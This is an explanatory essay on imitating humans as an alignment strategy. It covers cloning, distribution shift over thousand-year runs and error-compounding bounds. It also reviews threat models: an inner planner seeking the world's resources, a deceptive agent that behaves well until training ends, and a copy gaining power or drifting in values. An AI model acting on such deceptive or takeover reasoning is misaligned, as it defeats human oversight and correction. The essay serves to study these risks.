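# Imitating humans as an alignment strategy, and why very long runs are hard

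## The idea of imitating a human, and the problem of very long runs

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which engineers train a system on a record of someone's behaviour until it behaves the same way. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) trace its use to autonomous driving in the 1980s and helicopter flight in the 2000s. They add that researchers can also study language models as imitation learners, because the models learn to continue text as the people who wrote it did.

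Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced AI systems act as people intend, see a larger use for it. They would pick a person whose judgement and motives others trust, train a system to act as that person would, and then have the system do far more work than the person could. An *imitation learner*, or *imitator*, is a system trained to choose the actions a particular person or group would choose. The *demonstrator* is the person or group whose behaviour it copies (technical papers often write "expert"). In what follows, the demonstrator is usually Joe, a 40-year-old AI safety researcher who has agreed to let a laboratory copy him.

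### How the copying works

Suppose the laboratory records Joe at work for five years. Each entry pairs a situation (the page on his screen, a colleague's question, the notes he has made) with whatever Joe did next. *Behavioural cloning* means training a model on such a record alone to predict the next action, so nobody has to judge whether Joe's actions were good. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the method in four steps: collect the demonstrations, choose a form for the model, choose a loss function (a formula that measures how badly the model predicts), and adjust the model's parameters to make the loss as small as possible.

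What comes out is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The situation can include the whole past, so write π(a | h) for the probability of action a after history h. If the record holds n moments, the usual loss is

−log π(a₁ | h₁) − log π(a₂ | h₂) − … − log π(aₙ | hₙ)

where a₁ is what Joe actually did after history h₁, and so on. With natural logarithms, a moment adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave Joe's real action a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred.

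The formula uses probabilities because the record contains only one action per situation. If the model has Joe phoning a colleague and the record has him opening a spreadsheet, nobody can tell whether the call was unlike Joe or just something he happened not to do that morning. Cole Wyeth, an alignment researcher who favours copying people, argues in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) that a single sampled action is hard to score, so the trainer has to look at how much probability the model gave to the real one. People don't always do the same thing in the same situation, so a cruder version of cloning, which just counts the moments when model and demonstrator differ, suits them poorly.

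To run the finished imitator, the laboratory feeds it a situation, draws an action from the policy, carries the action out, and feeds in the resulting situation. The number of successive decisions in a run is the *horizon*, written T. Each new situation in training comes from Joe's life, whereas in a run it results from what the imitator has just done. Much of the trouble with long runs starts with this difference.

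### Why copy a person instead of writing down a goal

The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning, where the system tries things and receives a numerical reward for the results. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes the two by whether the human expert evaluates the system's behaviour, as in reinforcement learning, or demonstrates the task, as in imitation learning. For many tasks, demonstrating is much easier. Foster and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to grasp an object. A person can show the movement, but a reward formula that produces it can be hard to design.

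The gap seems even wider for research. A laboratory could reward a system for the number of theorems it proves, or for the approval of reviewers, but a capable system might score well on either by methods Joe would refuse to use. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an earlier essay on training advanced AI safely, describes the general worry. Nobody knows how to specify an objective that covers everything people care about, so in practice the system will optimise a stand-in, and even one that is almost right could have a disastrous optimum.

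Inverse reinforcement learning is a middle course. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) describes it as inferring the hidden reward that best explains the demonstrations. For Joe, that would mean estimating what he wants and then building a system that pursues it. If the estimate is slightly off, the laboratory again has an almost-right objective.

Copying Joe's actions doesn't require the estimate. The record includes his theorems, his mistakes, and his refusals, at least for the temptations that came up in those five years. Foster and colleagues point out that the demonstrator's policy in their mathematics can be any policy, not necessarily the best one, and the same is true of Joe's. The proposal therefore starts with someone people already trust, and its advocates argue that it is safe because a faithful copy should be about as safe as the original.

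### Why the copy has to outwork Joe

A perfect copy that works at Joe's pace gives the laboratory a second Joe, which is useful but hardly worth the trouble, and other developers won't wait. Wyeth concedes that a working copy would almost certainly gain less from extra computing power than the usual approach of training a huge model on text and then applying reinforcement learning to it. He hopes to make alignment research go at something like 100 times its present speed.

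The laboratory can run the copy faster than a brain runs, start the same program many times over, or leave one program going for longer than any career lasts. To compare these it helps to count in *subjective time*, which is time as the simulated person would experience it:

subjective years = speed relative to a human × calendar years

A thousand subjective years take ten calendar years at 100 times human speed, and about five weeks at 10,000 times. A laboratory that expected somebody else to build a dangerous system within the decade could therefore hope to complete 1,000 years of Joe's thinking first.

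The subjective length of a single run is what takes a copy beyond anything in Joe's experience, and high speed alone does not make a run long in that sense. If the laboratory runs the copy at 100 times human speed and switches it off after two days, the copy has lived through less than seven months. A thousand copies that each work for one subjective year produce a thousand years of work between them, but none gets past 41. People still want long single runs because much research cannot be divided among copies. What somebody can see in the thirtieth year of work on a problem may depend on the previous twenty-nine.

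People easily underrate how long such a run is compared with the evidence behind it. If Joe makes one decision a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, his five years of recording hold 600,000 decisions. If the copy keeps the same hours for 1,000 subjective years, its horizon T is 120 million. These figures are illustrative, but the ratio of 200 to 1 stays the same however many decisions we count per day.

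### A thousand years of Joe

The difficulty came up in an online exchange between Wyeth and Steven Byrnes, a researcher who doubts that imitation can capture how people learn. For the sake of argument, Byrnes supposed that one could find an algorithm that matches an adult called Joe, including how he learns. He asked why it wouldn't then be enough to run a million copies at 100 times speed and have them work together on the risks from AI. Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate a human faithfully for 1,000 years. He thought this sounded like a considerable distribution shift, and added that the right answer isn't even clear, since no human has lived that long. He allowed that shorter runs on many problems in parallel would be powerful, but presumed that they would sacrifice a lot of capability compared with easier options.

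His reply contains two different kinds of complaint. The first is about *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in a system's training data and the situations it meets in use. Training lowers the copy's average loss over the situations in Joe's record, but that doesn't guarantee a low average over the situations the copy will meet in the run. If those are different enough, the copy can score almost perfectly on the record and still produce nonsense in the run. Taken alone, this problem is a lack of evidence. The copy gets something wrong that Joe would have got right, and in principle one could find that out by asking him.

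The lack of a right answer is a worse problem, because more evidence of the ordinary kind would not solve it. The loss function compares a prediction with an action that Joe took. No such actions exist for Joe at age 1,040, either to train on or to hold out for testing. Asking the living Joe won't settle it either, because he is only 50 when a ten-year run at 100 times speed ends. One could define the target as whatever Joe would do if he lived that long, but that depends on how he stayed alive, who he lived with, and how much he remembered of the first nine centuries. Until someone specifies those details, "faithful" has no definite meaning for most of the run.

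### Three ways of leaving the record behind

"Distribution shift" also covers several things that could happen to Joe's copy, and a laboratory would have to handle them differently.

**The copy's own errors.** Joe rechecks a surprising result before he builds on it. The copy does the same in 999 cases out of 1,000. In the remaining case, it records a false lemma as proved, and the next month's work rests on that lemma. The copy is now working from a notebook that the real Joe would never have produced. The record doesn't show what Joe does with a notebook like that, so the copy is more likely to go wrong again. This is *error-induced shift*, in which the imitator's earlier deviations from the demonstrator lead it into unfamiliar situations. Roboticists know this problem well. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to observations missing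 from the demonstrations, and it warns that low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success once the robot acts for itself.

For this kind of shift, a right answer exists, and Joe can supply it by reading the spoiled notebook and showing what he would do next. Some training methods do this by asking the demonstrator about situations the learner has reached, although *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* notes that keeping a human in the loop is expensive. More exact copying also helps, because the learner makes fewer slips and so produces fewer strange notebooks.

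**The copy's circumstances.** Even if the copy imitates Joe without error, it is in a situation Joe has never experienced. The laboratory has probably cut it off from the outside world, it has no body and no family to go home to, and it may well know that it is a copy. At 100 times human speed, it waits more than four subjective days when a colleague takes an hour to answer a message, and over a month for an overnight reply. These conditions apply from the first minute, so a shorter run doesn't remove them.

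It is hard to say how much this matters. Wyeth discusses a *brain emulation*, a simulation built from the structure and activity of a person's brain. He accepts that one could ruin the alignment between a person and their emulation by running the emulation 10,000 times faster than everything else until it goes insane. He also thinks an emulation might plausibly turn against an original who forced it to work constantly for nothing in return. But he expects any basically competent scheme to avoid driving its emulation mad, though he doesn't defend this at length.

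Recording Joe for another five years in the same office would do little here. *Physical AI* distinguishes demonstrations from varied environments from repeated demonstrations under the same conditions, and the extra years would be the second kind. The laboratory would do better to give the copy surroundings close to Joe's own, or to record Joe while he works for some months in a closed room with slow correspondents. Those recordings can cover the isolation and the waiting, but Joe would still not be a copy, so part of the gap between his situation and the copy's would remain.

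Suppose the flawless copy of Joe starts at age 40 and lives in a simulated town that runs at the same speed as the copy, with his house and good company. After 80 subjective years the copy is 120, about as old as any human has ever been. At 100 times normal speed, this takes less than ten calendar months. The copy might learn something from records of other people about how a man changes between 40 and 90, but there are no records of anyone at 140.

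Wyeth expects that an emulation from a single upload would tend to drift away from its original's state of mind unless someone took deliberate countermeasures. One commenter on his essay could easily imagine that hundreds of years of changing values would produce a future self they would find horrifying and no longer count as themselves. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the way their values change and that adults are much more stable than children, which may be true over the decades that anyone has observed. A faithful copy would also have to keep learning as Joe does, and Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that imitation cannot teach it to do this.

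Copying Joe more exactly doesn't solve the problem of aging, because an exact copy gets older too. Joe can say whether he likes what the copy has become, but he has no special knowledge of what he would do at 1,040. So the laboratory has to either stop each run before the copy gets far past the ages people have reached, or decide on some other grounds how a very old Joe ought to turn out.

In an actual run these causes would be mixed together, and any of them could produce the same symptom. Suppose the copy stops checking its proofs in subjective year 300. It may be relying on a false lemma that makes honest checks come out wrong, so that checking has come to seem pointless. Or perhaps anyone isolated with such slow correspondents would get careless. If the cause is the lemma, Joe can find and correct it, and if it is the isolation, the laboratory can improve the conditions. But Joe himself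 might simply be like this at 340, in which case it isn't clear that the copy has made a mistake.

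## Proposals that depend on imitated humans, and the case that they are safe

Since 2012, alignment researchers have proposed several plans that depend on a copied human. The plans differ in what the copy is for, and some hardly need a long run.

### From a simulated philosopher to a learned upload

Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to write down a goal for a very powerful AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI how to find out what is good, instead of listing what is good. Christiano starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and puts it in a simulated environment with powerful resources. The simulated person reflects there until they settle on a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. The AI's goal is to maximise that function. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading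 Problem* (2023), a blog essay critical of the plan, the reflection takes centuries.

Nobody has to carry out the simulation. Its description defines the AI's goal, just as "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" defines a number, and the AI has to estimate the result as best it can. The speed of the copy therefore doesn't matter, but what happens to the simulated person over those centuries matters a great deal, because the AI will act on whatever they decide. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every detail of the simulation becomes an ethical choice. Hungry people think badly and give less to others, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but knowing what hunger feels like is also part of why people sympathise with those who suffer. It also argues that the plan replaces the question of right and wrong with that of how long the simulation should last, on which nobody has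 strong intuitions.

Christiano claimed only that the plan was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution. One advantage it has over the thousand-year Joe is that, once someone has fixed the environment and the duration, there is a fact about what the simulated person would conclude, even if nobody can check it and the conclusion is bad.

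Four years later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, had a more modest goal. Taylor and colleagues (2016) made "robust human imitation" one of eight topics in MIRI's research agenda for machine learning. *New paper* (2016), MIRI's announcement of the agenda, lists the topic under "act-based agents", hypothetical systems that act on what their users want in the short term. The problem is to train a system that can imitate people at complex and difficult tasks. The imitation only has to last as long as the task, and its output is the finished work.

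MIRI's slides on the agenda use the example of drawing the kind of picture a human would draw. One could train two networks against each other, an imitator that draws and a distinguisher that tries to tell its pictures from human ones. MIRI asks whether the distinguisher has to be smarter than the imitator, and by how much. If the distinguisher misses a difference, training does not remove it, and differences are easier to miss on harder tasks.

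In 2019 Michael Cohen, now at the University of California, Berkeley, asked in *Just Imitate Humans?* whether imitation alone might be enough. He proposed recording a group of people at a computer, learning the policy of the whole group, and running many fast copies, hoping they could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. He left open how closely a practical system could approximate an ideal predictor. When a commenter listed known difficulties, including how to train such an imitator safely, he answered that supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) would work. He admitted this was a non-answer but thought the necessary approximations were attainable, given that humans exist.

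John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, later considered simulating alignment researchers and having them solve the problem. He distinguishes two plans. In the ideal one, somebody simulates the researchers themselves for a long time in a stable, research-friendly environment. The usual proposal is instead to prompt a language model for, say, a post that Wentworth will write in 2050. He thinks such prompts get more dangerous as the date gets later, because the model has to predict the world the post comes from, including any AI that has taken it over. Still, he calls imitation the best of the "dumb alignment ideas", since the simulated researchers should do no worse than the real ones would have done. If he had no better option, he would prompt for research from the near future and read it before going further.

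Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* begins with what he calls an existence proof. If someone scanned a human brain and ran a faster emulation, the result would be more capable than the original and, he expects, still care about the same things. Nobody can make such a scan yet, so he proposes that a learning system gradually approximate an emulation by predicting the person's actions, aided by brain measurements. He wants a copy of one particular person because he doesn't believe in "human values" in general. The copy would do alignment research and write its own software tools. If the world couldn't pause more dangerous AI work, the copy would also have to learn to improve itself safely, which he expects to be very hard.

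He wants the emulation to run "for a long time" but doesn't say how many years, and his plan doesn't require the 1,000 years he discussed with Byrnes.

| Proposal | Who is copied | Length of a single run | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2012 | One person, as a brain model | Centuries, which nobody has to carry out | A utility function for an AI |
| MIRI, 2016 | A person doing a hard task | As long as the task | The finished task |
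| *Just Imitate Humans?*, 2019 | A group at a computer | No figure | Enough work to prevent dangerous AI |
| Wentworth | Alignment researchers | "A long time" if simulated | Alignment research |
| *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, 2025 | One chosen person | "A long time", no figure | Alignment research, at perhaps 100 times present speed |

Of these proposals, only Christiano's explicitly calls for a run of centuries. With the others, the more research people hope to get from the copy, the longer they would want to run it.

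### Cohen and Hutter's argument

Cohen came back to the subject with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in *AI Magazine*, argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. One can set their argument out as four premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
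2. If someone did, they would very probably not accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then let humanity die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and easy to tell from one.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

An imitation learner would therefore very probably not attempt a takeover. A system trained to maximise reward may find that controlling people gets it more reward. An imitator is instead trained to be hard to distinguish from a person, so it should become less likely to attempt a takeover as it improves. Cohen and Hutter think that anyone who expects an imitator to kill us all bears the burden of proof and should carefully defend every step of their argument. They want regulators to restrict AI systems that plan over the long term and to apply lighter rules to imitation learners.

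The conclusion is only about extinction. It could still be true if Joe's copy became a fairly bad ruler, although the first premise counts against the copy becoming any kind of ruler.

The third premise largely avoids MIRI's worry about the distinguisher, because anyone could tell Joe from something that had wiped out humanity, while it takes an expert to tell a subtly wrong proof from one of Joe's. But noticing the difference after a takeover would be too late to correct anything. Training compares the copy with Joe only on the record, which contains no takeover, so the laboratory has to rely on the fourth premise for everything after the record ends.

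Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments for the opposite view. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a predictor needs a goal-directed part to manage its attention, and that simulating a human planner puts a real planner inside the machine. Christiano suggested that a predictor might attribute its data to alien intelligences who will later insert harmful errors. David Krueger argued that the learner might pursue human aims in the best possible way instead of the way humans do. Gwern Branwen imagined a text imitator that mistakes itself for the AI in a takeover story, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a hidden agent that behaves well until training ends.

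### A planner inside the predictor

Most of these arguments are based on a fear that the system, while learning to predict Joe, will develop a part with its own goals, which will then take control of the output.

Such a part could arise because predicting Joe takes work and computing time is limited. If the next action is his verdict on a long proof, something in the imitator may have to decide what to compute first. It could check the weakest lemma, or look for a similar proof that Joe once rejected. The part that decides has the goal of predicting accurately. Yudkowsky worries that almost any goal is easier to reach with all the world's resources, so this part would try to get them.

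Cohen and Hutter remark that predicting one action is a very short-term goal, so world conquest would be an odd way to pursue it. Their main reply concerns what the subroutine would believe its choices can affect. In their Model N, a choice affects only the computation, up to the moment the prediction comes out. In Model M, a choice also affects the outside world, because the computation runs on a physical machine and might, for instance, disturb the hardware in an unintended way. The subroutine would have a reason to seek outside power only if it believed Model M.

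Both models fit everything the subroutine has observed, because engineers build computers so that calculations have no outside effects before they finish. Model N is simpler, so a good learner prefers it. A first unintended effect could still occur someday, but a subroutine that believes Model N has no reason to look for one.

Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M is more complicated than Model N even if the subroutine already needs a detailed picture of Earth, including the laboratory's computer, to predict Joe. That picture contains only the choice the subroutine actually makes. To choose, the subroutine has to compare options, most of which it won't take, so it needs an additional rule, which physics doesn't supply, for changing the state of one particular computer in the picture to match each option.

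This seems right for behavioural cloning on Joe's recorded life, but it is less clear for a long run, where what the copy writes in its notebook today comes back as input tomorrow. That feedback doesn't matter to a subroutine that optimizes only the current prediction. But one that optimizes accuracy over many predictions might use its outputs to make the copy's life duller, and so easier to predict. This is speculative, because ordinary cloning gives a subroutine no incentive to optimize beyond the current prediction, but 120 million decisions in a row provide more opportunity for it than a single prediction does.

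Yudkowsky's other argument concerns planning. To predict how Joe would buy computers, the imitator may have to work out which emails he would send and which payments he would make. Cohen and Hutter point out that this planning only produces values in memory, and that no computers are bought unless something sends the emails. To carry out a scheme of its own, the planner would need its own goal and would have to treat writing to memory as its way of acting on the world. Predicting Joe requires neither. It also doesn't require a perfect planner, because Joe is a bit lazy and doesn't use every resource available to him.

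In a run, the laboratory does send the emails. It sends the ones the imitator predicts Joe would send, so the outcome depends on how well the imitator has learned how Joe plans.

The hidden agent that Hubinger and colleagues describe is more devious, because it knows it is in training and imitates Joe so that training leaves it alone until it can act in the world. Cohen and Hutter make two main objections. First, such an agent must believe that it runs on a machine that will still exist after training next adjusts its parameters, and predicting Joe doesn't require that belief. Second, while the agent waits, it only approves the output of whatever part really imitates Joe, so it adds nothing to the prediction. Training keeps adjusting the parameters towards better prediction, so it should gradually remove the idle agent or put its machinery to better use.

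They concede that the second objection isn't conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built, and some designs use the same parameters for several jobs. They add that the original paper said only that deception might happen, and drew its examples from reinforcement learning. All of this reasoning about which computations are simple or useful gives good grounds for doubting that a hostile agent appears by default, but a laboratory about to start a long run would still want to inspect its own network.

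### Situations no human has been in

Even if no hostile agent appears and the copy imitates Joe well wherever anyone can compare the two, a long run gives us reason to doubt the premises.

No human has taken over the world, partly because no human has had the means. People sleep, die and need others to cooperate. The laboratory wants the copy because it has fewer of these limits. Over 1,000 subjective years, or across a million copies, Joe's ordinary habit of winning arguments and taking on responsibilities might add up to more control than any person has ever had, even if each action looked like something he would do. The first premise describes people with normal lives and resources, so it is much less convincing for a copy that has neither.

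The argument then depends mostly on the second premise, which is a guess about how people would behave in a position nobody has ever held. One objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the paper also appeared, was that we have no data on how a person behaves after suddenly gaining total power. The reply was that there would be many imitators and that they would gain power gradually.

The reply helps somewhat. We know quite a lot about people who gain power gradually, such as managers and ministers, and a laboratory could stop if the copy started to change for the worse. Many imitators could also keep each other in check, at least if they were copies of different people. But a million copies of Joe would share his blind spots, and might well agree on things the rest of us would reject. A gradual rise can also still end in total power, and then we again have no record of how humans behave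 in that position.

A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* had already raised a more general form of the problem: humans aren't safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so imitations of them aren't either. On this view, the problem comes from Joe himself, so copying him more accurately wouldn't remove it.

Wyeth is more optimistic about people. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* he considers an emulation of a randomly selected, psychologically normal person that ends up in sole control of the world. If it has a comfortable virtual environment and secure hardware, he expects it to protect the person it was copied from and try to improve her life. If a later, self-improved version turned against her, he thinks the emulation would not have intended it. He is confident about this but offers little evidence, and it's hard to see what the evidence could be. His claim also covers only the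 original person, and an emulation that cares about her "at least a little bit" might still govern everyone else badly.

Even an imitator that seems to match Joe's recorded behavior could have learned a slightly different planning process from his. Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) gives the example of a human who plans over a limited number of steps and an AI that infers the same process without the limit. If Joe never thinks more than twenty years ahead, five years of recordings may not show that limit clearly. The copy could then behave much like him at first and later begin to sacrifice everything to a goal nine hundred years away.

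Cohen and Hutter reply to Krueger that a predictor has to account for the whole record, and that no human has ever planned like something prepared to take over the world just to be sure. This answers the concern about a planner that tries to be optimal in every way, but it is less convincing against a planner with only one limit missing. Such a planner would presumably save more and take fewer risks than Joe does, even in an ordinary week, but the differences might be small.

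### Wyeth's partial dissent

Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learner to imitate well. Wyeth agrees with their general direction but not with that expectation. He suspects that imitation learning with massive neural networks is not safe by default, and he notes that Cohen was more pessimistic about generalisation in a follow-up paper with other colleagues. Wyeth claims only that some safe imitation algorithm should exist.

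His reason is Yudkowsky's argument about an alien actress who plays a human. Producing one plausible reply from Joe requires simulating him only once. Estimating the probability of his actual reply, which the training loss depends on, might require simulating him thousands of times and counting how often he gives it. The actress therefore has to be more capable than Joe, and training may produce a powerful optimiser to do the predicting. Wyeth accepts this argument. He isn't sure the optimiser would have long-term aims beyond prediction, but he doesn't trust it to keep acting like Joe in new situations.

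Wyeth thinks the problem is solvable, and more like ordinary machine learning than philosophy. If Joe always did the same thing in the same situation, simulating him once would be enough to predict him, with no need for an actress. Wyeth wants to get close to this by using brain data to make Joe easier to predict. He would also train the imitator from scratch instead of adapting a large existing model, so that if things go wrong, it probably won't start out much smarter than the person. He wants the training data to include everything about the outside world that affects Joe's next action. Otherwise the system has to learn to predict both Joe and the outside world, which he calls the biggest obstacle to getting the proposal right.

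So if the laboratory trains its strongest language model on Joe's record, it can't rely on Cohen and Hutter's argument to show that the result is safe. Their argument might hold for the imitator Wyeth wants to build, but nobody yet knows how to build it.

### How human does a safe AI have to be?

All of this assumes that being like a human is what makes an AI safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) questioned that assumption in a December talk on how human-like safe AI motivations need to be. He works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself. He argued against the claim in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs built with anything like current methods will have strange, alien drives and will therefore destroy everything we value.

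Carlsmith finds the alien drives plausible but doesn't think doom follows from them. An alien AI will do weird things in some unfamiliar situations, but it will cause a catastrophe only if it goes wrong in the situations that matter, and in a particular way that involves seizing power. Image classifiers are alien in this sense, because someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, yet they still do decently on most new pictures.

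He also doubts that human motives would be enough for safety. He says it is risky to make anyone, including a human, the arbitrarily powerful ruler of the universe. People also don't generally let others shut them down or brainwash them. And an AI with a human-like psychology might react as a human would to its situation, which he calls "really messed up" by human standards. Some of the precautions a laboratory might want to take with an AI would be wrong to impose on a person.

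He wants an AI that follows instructions safely, refuses to do seriously immoral things, and doesn't resist correction. A copy of Joe might be like that if Joe is, but its safety would then depend on Joe's character, and the laboratory would have to choose him with that in mind.

In the discussion afterwards, Carlsmith used the example of a brain emulation to separate two kinds of risk. Before putting an emulated man in a high-stakes position, you can get to know him well. But you shouldn't give him a strange intelligence-enhancing drug at the same time as you promote him, because the drug might change the psychology you have just tested. He thought new situations were a risk, but a much smaller one than new situations combined with a jump in ability.

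A long run falls between the two. Nobody has given the copy a drug, but after centuries of learning it is no longer quite the one the laboratory tested. The change is at least gradual, so the laboratory can test the copy again every subjective year or so and stop the run if it doesn't like what it finds.

An audience member asked Carlsmith how far an AI has to generalise, and whether he had in mind four hours of coherent work or a hundred years of a civilisation's labour. He answered that the main goal is AIs that do alignment research better than humans and deserve at least as much trust. They could then prepare the next generation, which would prepare the one after. If he is right, Joe's copy only needs to stay faithful long enough to help build and check its successor, rather than for a thousand years. But each handover also involves something new, and he concedes that it gets a lot harder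 if the successor works on different principles from the systems people have already studied.

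## How small copying errors grow with the length of a run

How long a copy stays faithful depends on how its small errors add up. Machine learning theorists have studied this since at least 2010, usually with robots and video games in mind. Depending on their assumptions, the damage is unaffected by the length of the run, grows with the square of that length, or grows exponentially with it. The answer for a person like Joe therefore depends largely on which assumptions fit him.

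### One slip and everything after it

Suppose for now that Joe always does the same thing in the same situation. The copy gets his action wrong in a fraction ε of the situations on Joe's own path, and each decision can cost between 0 and 1. One would hope that over T decisions the copy does worse than Joe by about εT. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can instead grow with the square of T. The reasoning goes like this:

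1. Start Joe and the copy in the same situation and give them the same luck. They stay together until the copy's first slip.
2. The chance that the first slip comes at decision t is therefore at most εₜ, the chance that the copy would disagree with Joe at decision t of Joe's own path.
3. After the slip, the copy may be somewhere Joe never went. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at that decision and at every later one, which comes to T − t + 1.
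4. The expected extra cost is at most the sum of εₜ × (T − t + 1) over all the decisions. No multiplier is larger than T, and the εₜ add up to εT, so the total is at most εT × T = εT².

If ε is the same at every decision, the sum is closer to half of that, because an average slip comes about halfway through.

With ε = 0.001, a copy that never recovers loses on average 0.05 decisions out of 10, about 5 out of 100, and 368 out of 1,000. Out of 10,000 it loses about 9,000, because it has almost certainly slipped early in the run. The loss grows quadratically only while a slip is still unlikely, and in much longer runs nearly every decision is lost. If we count every waking minute instead of just office hours, Joe makes about 350,000 decisions a year, or nearly 1,000 a day. A copy with this error rate would slip about once a day.

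Real problems can come close to the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction, which may be wrong. With an error rate of one in 1,000 during training, the paper's formula gives about 284 mistakes in a sequence of 1,000.

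Most slips in ordinary life do much less harm. Ross and colleagues give a second bound for cases where the demonstrator could repair the damage. Let u be the most harm that one wrong action can do if Joe takes over immediately afterwards. A run in which Joe takes over after t decisions differs from one in which he takes over after t − 1 by a single decision of the copy's, so the later handover adds expected harm of at most u times the chance that this decision is wrong. Adding this up over all T decisions gives a bound of uTε. If Joe can always get back on track within a few steps, u stays small however long the run is, and the bound grows only linearly with T. If a mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T².

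For the linear bound, though, ε must be the error rate in the situations the *copy* reaches, which we can't learn from Joe's record. The value of u also depends on how well Joe recovers. He may be excellent at repairing a notebook full of false lemmas, but this doesn't help the copy unless it has learned to do the same. Methods such as DAgger are meant to address this by having the demonstrator label situations the learner reaches.

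Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading T as how long a single mistake can propagate, which may be much shorter than the run. That seems to me the most useful way to think about Joe's copy. A misfiled email matters for a day or so, so 1,000 years of misfiled emails are many separate small mistakes. But a false lemma at the base of a theory, or a slight loss of interest in checking proofs, could matter for as long as the copy keeps working.

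### What no learner can avoid

The εT² bound leaves open whether a cleverer learner could do better. Ross and Bagnell's own example of quadratic growth doesn't settle this, because ordinary cloning solves that example perfectly after seeing one demonstration. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, therefore looked for a limit on every possible method. They proved that for any learner there is some problem on which its expected loss is at least about

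S × T² / N

where S is the number of possible situations and N the number of complete demonstrations. ("About" means up to a constant factor.) This holds even if the demonstrator never acts at random. It also holds if the learner can try things out for N runs and ask the demonstrator what to do in each situation it reaches.

Their proof relies on situations that never came up during learning. The learner doesn't know what the demonstrator would do there or where each action leads, so it has to guess, and Rajaraman and colleagues design the problem so that a wrong guess ruins the rest of the run. They also show that plain cloning of a non-random demonstrator never does worse than S × T² / N, again up to a constant, because its error rate on the demonstrator's situations is about S/N and the older bound multiplies that by T². So on the worst problems, no method beats plain cloning by more than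 a constant factor.

If a thousand-year Joe faced only 100 possible situations (S) over a run of 350 million decisions (T), keeping the loss to 1% of those decisions would take roughly 100 × S × T demonstrations. That is 3.5 trillion complete lives of 1,000 years each.

Loss can grow more slowly with the length of the run, T, if the learner knows exactly how the world responds to every action. For that case, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm whose loss grows at most as T to the power 1.5 when the demonstrator is non-random. A laboratory might know this much about a simulated town, but not about the progress of a research field.

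### When the length drops out

These numbers are so bad partly because the learner has to find a separate rule for every decision. It can't use what Joe does at decision 5,000 to predict what he will do at decision 5,001, even if he faces the same situation. People don't follow a separate rule for each decision, and neither do neural networks, which use the same parameters at every step.

Foster and colleagues worked out what happens when the rule can be shared. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, the formula that adds up −log π(a | h) over Joe's recorded actions. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so this loss measures how well the model predicts Joe's choices over a complete run. For a demonstrator who never acts at random, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

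loss ≤ 8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total payoff a run can have, M is the number of different rules the model could represent, and n is the number of complete demonstrations. T doesn't appear, so with a million possible rules, δ = 0.05 and a total payoff of at most 1, about 14,000 demonstrations keep the loss below 0.01 whether a run has 50 decisions or 50 million.

The proof uses the probability that Joe and the copy disagree at least once in a run. This probability is the same whether we let Joe act and check if the copy would ever have chosen differently, or let the copy act and check the same about Joe, because both runs are identical until the first disagreement. We can therefore measure the error on Joe's runs and apply it to the copy's runs without an extra factor of T. What happens after the disagreement can make the outcome worse by at most R.

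This requires the total payoff to stay below a fixed R. That fits a run with one result at the end, or a safety question such as whether the copy ever does something terrible. If every decision has its own payoff, R is as large as T and the loss grows linearly. The model must also use one rule throughout, or at least share its parameters across time. Otherwise ln M grows in proportion to T, and for non-random demonstrators with a payoff at every decision, the loss again grows as T², as in the result of Rajaraman and colleagues.

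Finally, Joe's rule has to be among the M rules the model can represent. Bagnell calls assumptions of this kind "generally far too strict". Foster and colleagues show that the effect of breaking this assumption depends on how the misfit is measured. If the best available rule differs from Joe's in a fraction of decisions, the older type of cloning, which counts mismatches, can lose RT times that fraction. If the best available rule is close to Joe's over complete runs, the logarithmic loss still gives a bound without T. But a model that is off by the same small amount at every decision will drift further from Joe over a longer run, so the misfit over complete runs grows with T, and so does the bound.

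### A Joe who doesn't always do the same thing

The proof above fails for real people because they are at least somewhat unpredictable. If Joe sometimes checks the lemma first and sometimes the references, two runs of the real Joe would soon differ, so a difference no longer shows that anything has gone wrong.

For random demonstrators, Foster and colleagues prove a bound whose main term is proportional to

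√(σ² × ln(M/δ) / n)

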